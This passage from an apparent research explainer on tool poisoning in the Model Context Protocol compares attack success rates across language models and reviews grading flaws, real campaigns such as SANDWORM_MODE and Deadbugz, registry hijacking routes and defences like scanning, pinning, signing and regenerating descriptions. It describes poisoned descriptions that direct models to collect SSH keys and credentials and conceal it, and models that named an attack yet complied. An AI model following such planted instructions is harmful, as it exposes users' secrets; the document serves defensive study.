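| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 44 / 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 66 / 530 | 12.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 77 / 530 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral | 114 / 527 | 21.6% |
| GLM-5 | Zhipu | 129 / 530 | 24.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Meta | 133 / 473 | 28.1% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | Alibaba | 159 / 533 | 29.8% |
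| Ministral 3 14B | Mistral | 183 / 533 | 34.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | OpenAI | 201 / 527 | 38.1% |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | 233 / 533 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | 233 / 529 | 44.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 235 / 533 | 44.1% |
| Nova Pro | Amazon | 245 / 493 | 49.7% |

The figure for Claude Fable 5 excludes runs in which the provider's content filter stopped the request before the model produced any output. The researchers classed these runs as errors. Counting them all as successful attacks would raise the rate to 13.5%, but there is little reason to do so because the filter blocked the requests.

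Explicit refusals are much more common in at least one newer model. Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused in 223 runs (42%), while every model in MCPTox refused in less than 3% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely refused, like the older models. It resisted the attack in 453 runs but explicitly refused in only 17 of them.

In four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 named the attack and then complied. Its attack success rate of 1.9% is consistent with Anthropic's report that it is more resistant to prompt injection than Sonnet 4.6. Nova Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3.2, which had the highest rates, showed no sign of recognising the instruction as malicious when they complied.

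### Are more capable models more vulnerable?

Wang and colleagues concluded that more capable models are often more vulnerable, because the attack exploits their skill at following instructions. This is plausible, since carrying out the attack requires a model to find a rule among many tool descriptions, connect it to the user's request and perform an extra step correctly. A weak model may fail at any of these, and its failure looks the same as resistance in the results.

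Their best evidence comes from Alibaba's Qwen3 models, because developers can turn reasoning on or off in the same model. The sizes below are in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model.

| Qwen3 model | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 41.8% | 14.0% |
| 14 billion | 27.1% | 5.1% |
| 32 billion | 58.5% | 23.7% |
| 235 billion | 50.6% | 17.2% |

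Reasoning made the attack more successful at every model size. The evidence that size affects vulnerability is weaker. Wang and colleagues point out that the 32-billion-parameter model was more vulnerable than the 8-billion, but the 14-billion was less vulnerable than the 8-billion, and the largest model was less vulnerable than the 32-billion.

Shaikh and Montaruli's results show that the claim does not hold in general. Three of Anthropic's newer models had the lowest attack success rates in the study, far below those of the company's earlier Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. Mistral's models showed the opposite trend, with Mistral Large 3 more vulnerable than both the much smaller Ministral 3 14B and the older Mistral Large 2. Shaikh and Montaruli infer that a developer's investment in safety training predicts resistance better than a model's size or age, but they did not measure that investment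 directly.

The results for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, show how hard it is to compare the two studies. In MCPTox, the attack succeeded 70.9% of the time against R1 and 56.5% against the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3. In the 2026 study, it succeeded 3.6% of the time against R1 and 44.0% against DeepSeek-V3.2. Neither team explains the difference. R1 may have been bad at making tool calls in general in the 2026 set-up, which would make it look safe. Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure how often each model completed its task without an attack, so their data can't be used to check this.

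The two findings are compatible if greater ability makes a model easier to exploit until its developer trains it to resist. Developers now train models this way, and the most capable models in the 2026 study were among the most resistant. Shaikh and Montaruli still warn that better instruction-following could increase the risk, because MCP gives a model no reliable way to tell a user's instruction from a similar one in a tool description. Someone choosing a model today can judge this risk better from the model's measured attack success rate than from its general ability.

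### What developers report about their newest models

AI companies publish their own prompt injection results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. These tests usually cover indirect prompt injection in general, so they do not directly measure how often poisoned tool descriptions succeed.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the success rate of indirect injection attacks against the model fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. OpenAI also dropped two older sets of injection tests because recent models scored too close to perfect on them to show further progress.

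OpenAI generated the attacks with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it also used to train Astra to resist injection. A model may do better against the kind of attacker it trained with than against an unfamiliar one. In its tests of harmful requests, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training, but it doesn't say that it did so for the 99.79% figure. Resistance also depends on the type of injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) notes that the preceding GPT-5.6 models resisted direct attacks in chat better than attacks that arrived through tools and external content.

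Anthropic's models have also improved. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in an injection test run by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% for Claude Opus 5, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. No attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, but that sample is too small to rule out a true rate of about 2%. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5, and by extension Fable 5, had the best result yet on a Gray Swan injection benchmark when the model was released, which fits Fable 5's low rate for tool poisoning.

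A model's vulnerability to attack can depend on the setting it runs in. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6% without added safeguards and 57.1% with them.

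Software around the model can also change the success rate. In Anthropic's browser tests, an attacker that adapted its approach had 100 attempts in each environment. Of the attacks that Claude Opus 4.5 encountered, 8.0% succeeded against the model alone and 1.4% with Anthropic's improved safeguards. A user who connects the same model to a different host may not have those safeguards.

### What a rate of 1.5% means

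Even a low success rate can become a considerable risk over many encounters. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, poisoned descriptions succeeded 1.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8. If every encounter has that same chance of success, independent of the others, the chance of at least one success in 100 encounters is 1 − 0.985^100, or about 78%. At Fable 5's rate of 0.4%, it is about 33%.

In real use, repeated encounters with a poisoned tool are unlikely to be independent. A programmer who uses the poisoned calculator every day shows the model the same description each time, often with a similar request. If the model ignored the instruction once, it will probably ignore it again. When Shaikh and Montaruli repeated their whole experiment, 93.5% of the individual combinations gave the same result.

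The 1.5% success rate is also an average over 45 scenarios. In an extreme case, 1.5% of descriptions would always work and the rest never would. A programmer who encountered the same description 100 times would then face a 1.5% risk rather than 78%.

Measured results for repeated attacks fall between these extremes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks in a Gray Swan benchmark had a success rate of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have been about 38% after ten and 99% after 100. The measured rate was roughly in line with this after ten attempts but much lower after 100, perhaps because some test situations were hard to attack however often the attacker tried.

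Dependence between encounters can also work against the user. An attacker can test tool descriptions on a copy of a popular model and publish only one that works. Everyone who uses that model with a similar set of tools then faces an attack that succeeds much more often than average. The attacker can also revise a remote server's description after each failure.

If an attacker reaches 10,000 programmers with an attack that has an average success rate of 1.5%, about 150 attacks should succeed, whether or not the outcomes are independent. The actual number is likely to be close to 150 if they are independent, but could be nearly zero or several thousand if they are not.

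### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

Both large studies used fixed sets of attacks. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they wrote theirs from general patterns and did not optimise them against any particular defence. Shaikh and Montaruli tested every model on the same 45 scenarios, which they based on published techniques. If a developer trained a model on similar examples, a low success rate would partly reflect the model's familiarity with the test.

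A real attacker can keep changing the text until it works. Shaikh and Montaruli cite MCP-ITP, a system that automatically writes poisoned descriptions, with a reported success rate of 84.2%. They also cite AdapTools, which adapts its attacks to the target and succeeded 2.13 times as often as fixed attacks. These figures come from different models and tests, so they can't be used to correct the 22.9% figure, but they suggest that results from fixed attacks underestimate what a persistent attacker could achieve.

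Other limits of the tests could make the measured success rates higher or lower than in real use. Each of Shaikh and Montaruli's tests was a single request, whereas real sessions can last for hours and give the instruction more chances to apply. Some of the scenarios only described a feature, such as a notification from the server, without using it. No user was present to refuse a call.

### When the grading is wrong

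A researcher can also misjudge what happened in a run. In *Labels Are Not Endpoints*, Ahmed and Abbas (2026) found this problem in their own earlier experiment. They had given four small models tools, some with clean descriptions and some with poisoned text, and concluded that attacks succeeded only where the text was poisoned.

Their grading program had made that result inevitable, because its grades depended on whether the text was poisoned. If it was, the program could record a successful attack whenever the model used two or more tools, even if the user's task required exactly those tools. With clean text, it counted the same behaviour as normal. When Ahmed and Abbas kept the model's behaviour the same and changed only whether the program treated the text as poisoned, it no longer graded 31 cases as successful attacks.

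They then graded the runs again without telling the grading program which descriptions were poisoned. Of 70 results originally recorded as successful or attempted attacks, 58 were ordinary completions of the user's task. Three verified transfers of protected data remained, along with one message to an unauthorised recipient that contained no protected data. All four involved the model Qwen2.5-7B.

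The experiment was also much smaller than it looked, because its 10,200 recorded runs came from only 180 distinct requests to the models, based on 15 underlying tasks. The models were set to give the same output for the same input, so the repetitions added no new evidence about the attack. In 84 of the 180 requests, including all 45 for one model, the output was not in the format needed to judge it. Ahmed and Abbas did not count these as resistance, since a model that cannot use the tools properly has not shown that it can withstand an attack.

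Shaikh and Montaruli's main measure is less prone to the first error. The attacker's web address appeared only in the malicious material, so a model that put it in a call was almost certainly following the attacker's text. The 290 runs in which a model only read the planted file are weaker evidence, because a model might open a file in a shared folder even without the poisoned text. The researchers did not include runs without that text, which would have shown how often this happens.

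The other two problems apply to some extent. Shaikh and Montaruli counted Pydantic AI's 250 rejected registrations as resistance, although no model had faced the attack in those cases. Most frameworks also pass on the same text, so running one scenario on one model in several frameworks partly repeats the same test. The 9,215 runs cover at most 810 pairings of a model with a scenario, and the researchers caution that the runs are not independent observations.

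The researchers checked their grading by hand in 1,259 transcripts, and the overall rate changed by only 0.1 percentage points when they repeated the experiment. The hand check is more reassuring, because an experiment can be perfectly repeatable and still flawed, as Ahmed and Abbas's was.

### What a single rate leaves out

*Weighing the Envelope* (Han, 2026) argues that a single success rate combines outcomes that require different responses. A model may refuse, follow only part of the instruction, make a tool call that the host blocks, or complete the theft. A developer who sees only the final rate cannot tell whether the model resisted or the host blocked the call.

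Han tested an agent with a malicious MCP tool that claimed to report a computer's status but ran an attacker's commands when called. The main measure was how often the model failed to refuse, whether or not the theft was completed. This rate was 90.6% with no protection. It fell to 9.4% when Han added an instruction to inspect the tool's code before using it and to treat the tool as dangerous if the code was unavailable. It rose to 61.7% when the agent's long-term memory also contained a false record that the user had approved the tool.

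The malicious tool was the same throughout, so a rate measured with an empty memory may poorly predict how often the attack succeeds against an agent that has been in use for months. A low rate of completed theft can also be misleading. When the agent could not do its task without the malicious tool, the added instruction sharply reduced completed thefts, but Han still found data leaking locally in 76.1% of runs.

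## What has been found in public servers and real incidents

Laboratory tests show that poisoned tool descriptions can work, but not whether attackers use them. The most widely repeated figure for actual use is that about 5.5% of public MCP servers contain tool poisoning.

### Where the 5.5% figure comes from

*Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,899 open-source servers, 343 from MCP's official collection and 1,556 from GitHub. SonarQube, a general tool for finding flaws in code, reported vulnerabilities in 7.2% of the servers. The scanner mcp-scan, which Invariant Labs built for MCP, reported tool poisoning in 5.5%.

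It is unclear how many servers that percentage represents. Of 1,899 servers, 5.5% would be about 104. But mcp-scan reads tool descriptions from a running server, and many published servers are hard to get running. *Rethinking MCP Security* (An, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists the study as covering 1,899 servers as code but only 83 as running programs. If the 5.5% refers to a group of about 83, it represents four or five servers. No whole number out of 83 gives 5.5%, so the group may have been a slightly different size. Huang and colleagues, who compared the seven applications, repeat the figure as a share of all 1,899 servers without making this distinction.

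The figure also does not measure intent. In their summary, Hasan and colleagues describe tool poisoning as a vulnerability that servers "suffer from" and do not claim that the developers meant to attack anyone. An honest description can resemble a poisoned one. Li and Gao give the example of an email-listing tool whose description includes a block marked as important. The block directs the model to another tool for removing an email from the inbox. A scanner has reason to flag that text, but the instruction is part of managing the user's mail.

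An and colleagues tested the reliability of such scanners by running eight of them on a collection that included 37,288 working servers. At least one scanner flagged 96.89% of the servers it could interact with. When the researchers checked a sample of alerts by hand, on average only 45.53% of each scanner's alerts were correct, and the rate for the worst scanner was 10.40%. On average, two scanners both flagged only 15.66% of the servers that either one flagged. The scanners detected only 24.17% of cases with known vulnerabilities.

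These results cover every kind of security alert, so they do not give an error rate for tool poisoning. They are still a good reason not to treat one scanner's alerts as a count of attacks.

### What happened when people checked the alerts

Li and Gao collected 67,057 server listings from six registries in June and July 2025. They extracted tools from about 31,000 of these listings, some of them duplicates, and searched the tool descriptions for suspicious wording, which flagged 18 servers. They read the flagged descriptions and found that most of the servers were proofs of concept, including a deliberately vulnerable one for teaching security. Five had ordinary tools whose descriptions included instructions to call another tool, as in the email example. Li and Gao did not identify any of the 18 as a real attack.

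Christopher Lusk, an independent researcher, reached a similar result in northecho-dev's *The MCP Threat Model Has a Blind Spot. 1,139 Servers Prove It* (2026). His scanner flagged seven of 1,139 servers for instructions in descriptions or schemas. He checked all seven and confirmed no tool poisoning. Two were security tools that contained attack phrases in order to detect them. Another was a test file, one used injected instructions to protect its own model, and one had a harmless parameter description. He does not explain the other two.

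Lusk's conclusion that "no one is exploiting" the weakness goes further than his evidence. If his scanner caught every poisoned description and his servers were a random sample, finding none in 1,139 would suggest that fewer than about 0.3% of servers have one. But his scanner and Li and Gao's both look for suspicious patterns, and an effective poisoned description can read like a tool's normal requirements. Both studies also examined published code, while the operator of a remote server can send clients a description that appears in no public repository.

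Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Component Manipulation to System Compromise*, instead used a detector that runs a server's tools in a simulated host and checks whether each tool's behaviour departs from its stated purpose. It identified two malicious servers among 1,672 from public marketplaces, or about 0.12%. The detector also looks for malicious code, so this count is not specific to poisoned descriptions either. The researchers noted that only a handful of real malicious MCP servers had been publicly disclosed.

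Given these checks, the share of public servers with descriptions written to attack users is probably far below 5.5%. The checks cannot show how many such servers exist outside the public listings.

### How a malicious server could reach users through a registry

A registry is a site where developers list servers and users look for them. Four of the six registries that Li and Gao studied mainly link to servers stored elsewhere, almost always on GitHub. Li and Gao found that the registries did little to vet submissions, so an attacker can list a new server. An attacker can also take over a listing that users already trust.

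One way to add malicious instructions to an honest developer's server is to find a working GitHub access token belonging to the developer. Some developers had pasted their tokens into the example server configurations displayed on the registry mcp.so. Li and Gao found nine tokens in 5,659 configurations, of which five still worked in July 2025. When they repeated their search after reporting the problem, they found only one token, which had expired.

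Attackers can also exploit deleted GitHub accounts, because GitHub makes their names available again after 90 days. Li and Gao found 212 listings that pointed to deleted accounts whose names anyone could register. An attacker could register one of these names and recreate the missing server, and anyone who followed the old listing would then reach the attacker's version.

Another 304 listings pointed to accounts that their owners had renamed. GitHub redirects visitors from the old name to the new one, but stops if someone else registers the old name and recreates the repository there. The listing works normally until an attacker does this, so users don't see a broken link that could alert them.

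Package names can also mislead users. On npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages, developers often add "mcp" or "mcp-server" to a product's name. Li and Gao found 408 groups of packages whose names differed only in such additions. In about four-fifths of these groups, the packages had different maintainers. Many are probably honest attempts to build a server for the same product, but a user would have trouble spotting an impostor among them.

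A hijacked package can also reach people who installed it before the hijacking. Developers often start local servers with `npx`, which fetches any new version from npm on each run if it is configured to use the latest one. The user could then get the attacker's version without choosing to update.

Li and Gao's counts show how many openings an attacker could have used. They do not report that anyone had used one.

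### What counts of exposed servers measure

In April 2026 Censys, a company that scans the internet, counted 12,520 MCP services that answered requests from outside. The count does not measure whether their operators are honest.

Exposure mainly endangers the server's owner. If a company leaves a database server open to the internet without a login, a stranger may be able to read the database. In the calculator attack, the server's operator endangers its users, and could steal their SSH keys even if the calculator required them to log in. Conversely, an honest organisation may leave a documentation server open because anyone is welcome to read it.

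*Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that 91.8% of the servers its researchers audited by interacting with them had no OAuth login. OAuth is a common way for users to grant access without sharing a password, but some of these servers may have used another kind of login. The study also found 687 tools that could run shell commands without access controls. This is indirectly related to tool poisoning, because a stranger who can run commands on a legitimate server may be able to rewrite its tool descriptions.

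Exposure counts can also become outdated within days, as 41.6% of confirmed servers in the same study disappeared between measurements about 72 hours apart. Internet scans miss local servers that use standard input and output, because those servers do not listen for network connections.

### The postmark-mcp package

The best-known malicious MCP server stole data through its code rather than its tool description. Postmark, a service for sending email, publishes an official MCP server on GitHub. In September 2025 a developer with no evident connection to the company published a copy on npm under the name postmark-mcp. The security company Koi found that version 1.0.16 contained one extra line of code, which blind-copied every email to an address the developer controlled.

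The model asked the server to send an ordinary email, and the server's own code added the hidden recipient. Koi's original post explains that the AI could not detect this addition. Several accounts nevertheless describe the incident as an attack on the model. The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party*, for example, reports that the new line "told agents" to copy the messages. Koi's post may have encouraged this reading, since it includes a rhetorical passage about an AI obeying a tool's instruction to copy everything to a random address.

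Postmark-mcp is therefore a malicious server and, for anyone who had installed an earlier version, a rug pull. It is not tool poisoning. The developer did not need to influence the model, because the server already received every email it was supposed to send.

The scale of the theft is uncertain. Koi estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen each day, but presented its numbers as guesswork. It reported 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that about 20% were in active use, and treated these as 300 organisations with 10 to 50 emails a day each. The Hacker News (2025) reported 1,643 downloads in total, and a download does not show that anyone used the package.

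Koi also described a tool that developers had come to rely on over fifteen harmless versions. According to The Hacker News, the developer uploaded the package on 15 September, while The Stack links the malicious update to 17 September. If the first date refers to the earliest version, users had at most about two days to come to rely on it. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi made contact, but this did not remove copies already installed.

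### Two campaigns that did use tool descriptions

Attackers have tried tool poisoning outside research. In February 2026, security companies reported on SANDWORM_MODE, malware that spread through npm packages named to resemble popular developer tools. SecurityWeek reports that it installed a malicious MCP server for use with Claude Code, Cursor, Continue and Windsurf. According to SC Media, the server offered three tools with ordinary names, including one presented as a code checker. The tool descriptions contained instructions for the assistant to collect SSH keys, cloud credentials and other secrets.

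This shows that someone put poisoned descriptions into working malware. Unlike in the calculator attack, the malware was already running on the victim's computer and could have opened many of the same files itself. The attackers may have hoped that file access by a familiar coding assistant would look less suspicious. Nobody could tell from the stolen credentials alone whether the assistant or the malware's other code had taken them. Endor Labs, which analysed the campaign separately, reported that all the known packages had been removed from npm.

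A case from August 2026 more closely resembles the calculator example. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes a remote server called productivity-suite that offered to format and summarise text. After a client made three ordinary tool calls, the server began to return different tool descriptions, which told the model to look for SSH keys, cloud credentials and the user's command history, and to hide this from the user. Fogel's team at Pillar Security observed the malicious text by sending the server harmless requests, and found that the text matched the server's public source code.

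The person behind the server tried to get it into other people's projects. On 10 August, one GitHub account submitted 23 pull requests to unrelated AI and developer projects within 74 minutes. Seventeen would have added the remote server to a project's MCP configuration, four would have run a hidden local script, and two were submissions to directories. If a maintainer had accepted one of the configuration changes, developers who used the project's settings could have connected to the server without looking for it.

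When Fogel reviewed the requests, 19 were closed and four were open, and no project had merged any of them through GitHub's normal process. Fogel does not report a victim. The operator's motive is unclear, since the same account had published the malicious source code. The operator could have been a careless thief or someone running an experiment on strangers.

### Why a successful theft could go unnoticed

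No public report appears to name a person or organisation that lost files because a model followed a poisoned tool description. ContextCrush was a demonstrated flaw with no reported exploitation, and Microsoft's invoice scenario does not identify a real company.

Microsoft's statement that the scenario's techniques were observed in 2026 deserves some weight, because its incident responders investigate attacks that customers never make public. But the statement gives no count or exact date, and "observed" could mean attempts, successful thefts or authorised tests. Microsoft also recommends its own security products in the same post. SANDWORM_MODE and Deadbugz make it easy to believe that attempts occurred, but they don't help establish that any succeeded.

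The absence of a confirmed theft is weaker evidence of safety here than it would be for ordinary malware. Each of the agent's actions can look normal, as in Microsoft's scenario, so security software may not flag any of them. An investigator would have to connect a file read with a later tool call, and then find the tool description that linked them. That description may be gone if the host did not keep old tool lists, because the operator of a remote server can restore the harmless version at any time. The Deadbugz server returned different text depending on how many calls a client had made.

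The victim may also discover the theft much later and somewhere else. If someone uses a stolen SSH key to log in to another machine, that machine's records show a login with a valid key. The key's owner might suspect a lost laptop or an infected package long before suspecting a calculator tool. Fogel advises anyone who connected to the Deadbugz server to preserve the MCP client's logs before cleaning up, since they may be the only record of what the model read and did next.

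## Checking tool descriptions, and who is expected to do it

The host receives each tool description before the model does, so software can examine the text at that point without relying on the user to read it. The software can scan the text for suspicious instructions, compare it with a version the user approved, check who signed it, or discard it and write a new one.

| Method | What it takes in | What it does | What it produces | Main failure |
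|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning | The current text | Looks for signs of an attack | An alert or a rejection | Misses unfamiliar wording and flags honest instructions |
| Pinning | The current definition and a fingerprint of the approved one | Compares them | "Same" or "changed" | Accepts a definition that was malicious from the start |
| Signing | The definition, its signature and the publisher's public key | Checks that the publisher signed exactly this text | "Valid" or "invalid" | Accepts a malicious definition if its publisher signed it |
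| Regeneration | The tool's source code | Works out what the code does | A new description | Needs the code and assumes it is honest |

### Scanning for suspicious instructions

The simplest scanners look for fixed patterns. Shaikh and Montaruli, whose audit found no framework that checked descriptions, built such a scanner to see how much it would help. It flagged descriptions that contained an instruction pattern, such as a command followed by a tool name or web address. It also flagged encoded text and any description longer than 500 characters. These checks don't need a model and run once, when the host loads the tools, so they add almost no delay.

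The researchers ran the scanner on the 95 tool descriptions in their 45 attack scenarios and on 125 harmless descriptions from ten servers, including GitHub's and the MCP project's own reference servers.

| Check | Attack scenarios rejected | Harmless descriptions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pattern | 20 of 45 (44.4%) | 6 of 125 (4.8%) |
| Encoded text | 0 of 45 | 1 of 125 (0.8%) |
| More than 500 characters | 2 of 45 (4.4%) | 3 of 125 (2.4%) |
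| Any of the three | 20 of 45 (44.4%) | 9 of 125 (7.2%) |

The instruction patterns accounted for every detection, and the other two checks added only false alarms.

Only 26 of the 45 scenarios targeted the description field. Some of the others put the malicious text in places such as a tool's result, which a scan of descriptions cannot detect. The published totals don't show how many of the 20 rejected scenarios were among those 26. Even if all of them were, the scanner caught at most 77% of the attacks that targeted descriptions. It missed some of these attacks because its patterns did not cover their wording.

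Six of the nine false alarms came from descriptions in which an honest developer had mentioned a related tool, as in "Use read_text_file instead".

A scanner can also use a language model to judge the text. *TRUSTDESC* describes one such detector, DataSentinel, which gives a model a test instruction followed by the suspect text. If the model doesn't carry out the test instruction, the text probably contains another instruction that diverted it. This method can catch wording that nobody has listed. However, *TRUSTDESC* also cites research in which DataSentinel failed against descriptions that another program had written to make a model choose a tool.

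An attacker can mislead a model without writing a suspicious instruction, by praising a tool so that the model prefers it to a competitor. *TRUSTDESC* gives the example of Context7 and exa-mcp-server, two real servers that fetch programming documentation. The description of exa-mcp-server promised the "highest quality" results and strongly encouraged the model to use it for any coding task, and a model could choose it even when the user had asked for Context7. This may be ordinary marketing, and it doesn't take anyone's files, but an attacker whose tool the model calls more often has more chances to receive something valuable.

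### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a registry holds 10,000 tool descriptions, 1% of which are malicious, and the scanner performs as it did in the test.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 44 | 56 | 100 |
| Harmless | 713 | 9,187 | 9,900 |
| Total | 757 | 9,243 | 10,000 |

Only 44 of the 757 alarms, or about 6%, would be true. The scanner flags a much larger share of malicious descriptions than of harmless ones, but there are 99 times as many harmless ones. As a formula, the share of true alarms is:

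(0.01 × 0.444) ÷ (0.01 × 0.444 + 0.99 × 0.072) ≈ 0.059

A clean result would also be weak evidence that a description is safe. Of the 9,243 descriptions that passed, 56 would be malicious, or 0.6%, compared with 1% before the scan.

The detector that tested 1,672 public servers found two malicious ones, so the real share of malicious descriptions is probably below 1%. If the share were 0.1%, fewer than one in 100 alarms would point to a description that is actually malicious.

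These figures are rough, partly because the two rates measure different things. The 44.4% is a share of scenarios, which had about two descriptions each, and the scanner rejected a scenario if it flagged either one. The 7.2% is a share of single descriptions and comes from a small sample, so the true rate could plausibly be from 4% to 13%. Across that range, if 1% of descriptions were malicious, between 3% and 10% of alarms would be true.

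Even so, a scanner may be worth running on a few tools, because a person can read every description it flags. The MCP project's filesystem server has 14 tools, so at a false-positive rate of 7.2%, a user who connects a server of that size should expect about one false alarm. False alarms become a problem when a host rejects flagged tools automatically, or shows so many warnings that users learn to dismiss them.

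### Pinning an approved definition

Invariant Labs recommended pinning as a defense against rug pulls. When the user approves a tool, the host calculates and stores a hash of its definition, a short string that in practice changes if even one letter of the definition does. The host recalculates the hash whenever the server sends the definition again. If the two hashes differ, the host can block the tool until the user has looked at the change. This check doesn't require the host to interpret the text. A hash can't be turned back into text, so the host must also keep the approved definition to show the user what changed.

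Pinning would have detected the change in the Deadbugz server's descriptions, provided that the client fetched them again and compared them.

The hash has to cover the whole definition, including parameter names, because Kosman's attack used only parameter names. The host also has to keep the hash between sessions. Shaikh and Montaruli found that all twelve frameworks request the tool list at most once per session, so a framework that discarded the hash when the session ended would never have a second list to check against it.

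Pinning raises an alarm only when a description has changed, but most changes will be legitimate corrections and new features. Pinning also can't help if the first version was malicious. If the calculator's description already included the request for the SSH key when the programmer approved it, the host would keep accepting that text. It would raise an alarm only if the stranger later changed the description, even if the change was to remove the request.

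### Signing definitions

*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes adding digital signatures to MCP through an Enhanced Tool Definition Interface. A tool's publisher creates a pair of keys and uses the private key to sign the tool's name, description, schema, version number and list of permissions. The client uses the public key to confirm that the owner of the private key signed exactly that definition. The client might receive the public key with the host application or from a trusted registry.

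If the signature is missing or invalid, the host can hide the tool, warn the user or refuse to run it. If the signature is valid, the client compares the version and hash with those the user last approved, and asks for approval again if the version is new. Different text under an old version number suggests tampering, but the proposed procedure is still to ask the user whether to approve the tool again, and the user may do so out of habit.

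In another version of the proposal, publishers use OAuth. An identity provider that the client trusts vouches for the tool and can revoke the tool's credentials if someone steals them.

Unlike pinning, signing can expose an impostor the first time a user encounters it. The developer of the fake postmark-mcp package could copy Postmark's code but could not have produced Postmark's signature. Signing would have protected users only if Postmark had signed its own server and users' hosts had been set up to check for Postmark's key.

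Bhatt and colleagues use "tool poisoning" mainly to mean this kind of impersonation. In their example, an attacker copies the name and description of a trusted company's document scanner and steals whatever users give the copy. Their claim that signatures counter tool poisoning is therefore best read as a claim about impersonation. They published code to show that the design is feasible, but did not measure how many attacks it stops.

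### Sameness and origin are not honesty

A matching hash shows that the text hasn't changed, and a valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed it. The stranger who runs the calculator can sign the poisoned description with their own key, and the signature will be valid.

Neither method shows how a remote program behaves. Bhatt and colleagues describe a wallpaper tool whose provider keeps its name and version but changes the program on the server so that it also uploads financial documents. If the tool's definition stays the same, so does its hash. They suggest including a hash of the tool's API contract, a formal description of the requests its server accepts. But a provider can change what the program does with a request without changing the request's form.

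A signature is still useful when it can't prevent a theft. The operator of a remote server can restore a harmless description afterwards and deny having sent anything else. If the host kept the signed copy, an investigator could show which key had signed the malicious text. A registry could then block everything else signed with that key, though the attacker could start again with a new key.

In *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group whose contributors include Google, IBM and Anthropic, recommends remote attestation as an additional check. The server runs in a protected part of a processor, and the hardware reports a measurement of the code running there. A client can refuse to connect if the measurement doesn't match the expected one. Attestation shows which code the server is running, but someone still has to read that code to find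 out whether it is safe.

### Writing a new description from the code

Scanning, pinning and signing all leave the server's own tool description in the model's context if the description passes the check. *TRUSTDESC* presents a system that replaces that description with one based on the tool's source code.

The system first finds the function that runs when a model calls the tool, then follows that function's calls to other functions and leaves out code the tool can never reach. It deletes all comments, where an attacker could have written instructions. It also cuts long names in the code to 20 characters and removes promotional words from them. A language model then describes the remaining code.

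Models sometimes misread code, so the system turns each claim it can test into a small task and runs the tool. In one case, the model wrote that a spreadsheet tool would add a missing equals sign to a formula. The tool returned an error when the system tried this, so the system removed the claim.

The researchers tested the new descriptions on 208 tasks involving 52 tools. An agent completed 84.1% of the tasks with the developers' descriptions and an average of 87.7% with the new ones, so replacing the text didn't make the tools harder to use. The improvement may be partly because many of the originals were poor. Seven of the 52 tools had no explanation of their arguments. Producing each description with Google's Gemini 3 Flash cost about 1.3 cents and took 26 seconds.

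There is much less evidence on attacks. The researchers collected seven public examples of poisoned or misleading descriptions, including an addition tool that requested an SSH key. They compared the old and new text by hand and found none of the harmful wording in the new versions. A method that failed a third of the time would still pass all seven tests about 6% of the time. The design is a better reason for confidence, because the system never copies the original description.

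An attacker who knows this can try to influence the new description through the code. In another test, an automated attacker renamed functions and variables over 15 rounds to make its copy of a tool more attractive than the original. The agent chose the copy between 44.7% and 67.4% of the time (chance would be 50%), and the rate didn't rise over the rounds. The test didn't measure whether such names could lead a model to give away a file.

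The researchers assume that the code does nothing malicious, such as sending files to an attacker, and leave that problem to other software. Their method therefore suits tool shadowing. In Invariant Labs' email attack, the malicious server's code needed only to add numbers, because the theft happened through the trusted email tool. A description based on that code would mention addition but not email.

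### When the code is on someone else's machine

The calculator runs on the stranger's computer, so the programmer has no code to analyse. *TRUSTDESC* treats remote and closed-source tools as out of scope. The researchers had to remove eight of the 20 servers in its random sample because they were remote or required paid accounts.

The stranger could publish source code, but the programmer couldn't tell whether the server was running it. Remote attestation could establish this if the server supported it, but a stranger who wanted to steal files would have no reason to support it. A host could refuse every remote server that doesn't support attestation, but at present that would probably exclude nearly all of them.

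A host could still replace the stranger's descriptions with its own. The editor's developer could write them for popular remote tools, or software could send the calculator some test numbers and describe what came back. Such tests show only how the server behaved at the time, and the Deadbugz server waited for three calls before changing its descriptions. Testing is also a bad idea for a tool that sends messages or spends money. But even an incomplete description written by the host would leave out the stranger's instruction to read the SSH key. The stranger could still put instructions in the results of calls, and in parameter names if the host kept them.

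### What annotations can add

Servers can also describe their tools through annotations. The current specification has four that describe behaviour, and their default values assume the worst.

| Annotation | What it indicates | Default if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't change anything | False |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call has no further effect | False |
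| `openWorldHint` | It deals with outside people or systems | True |

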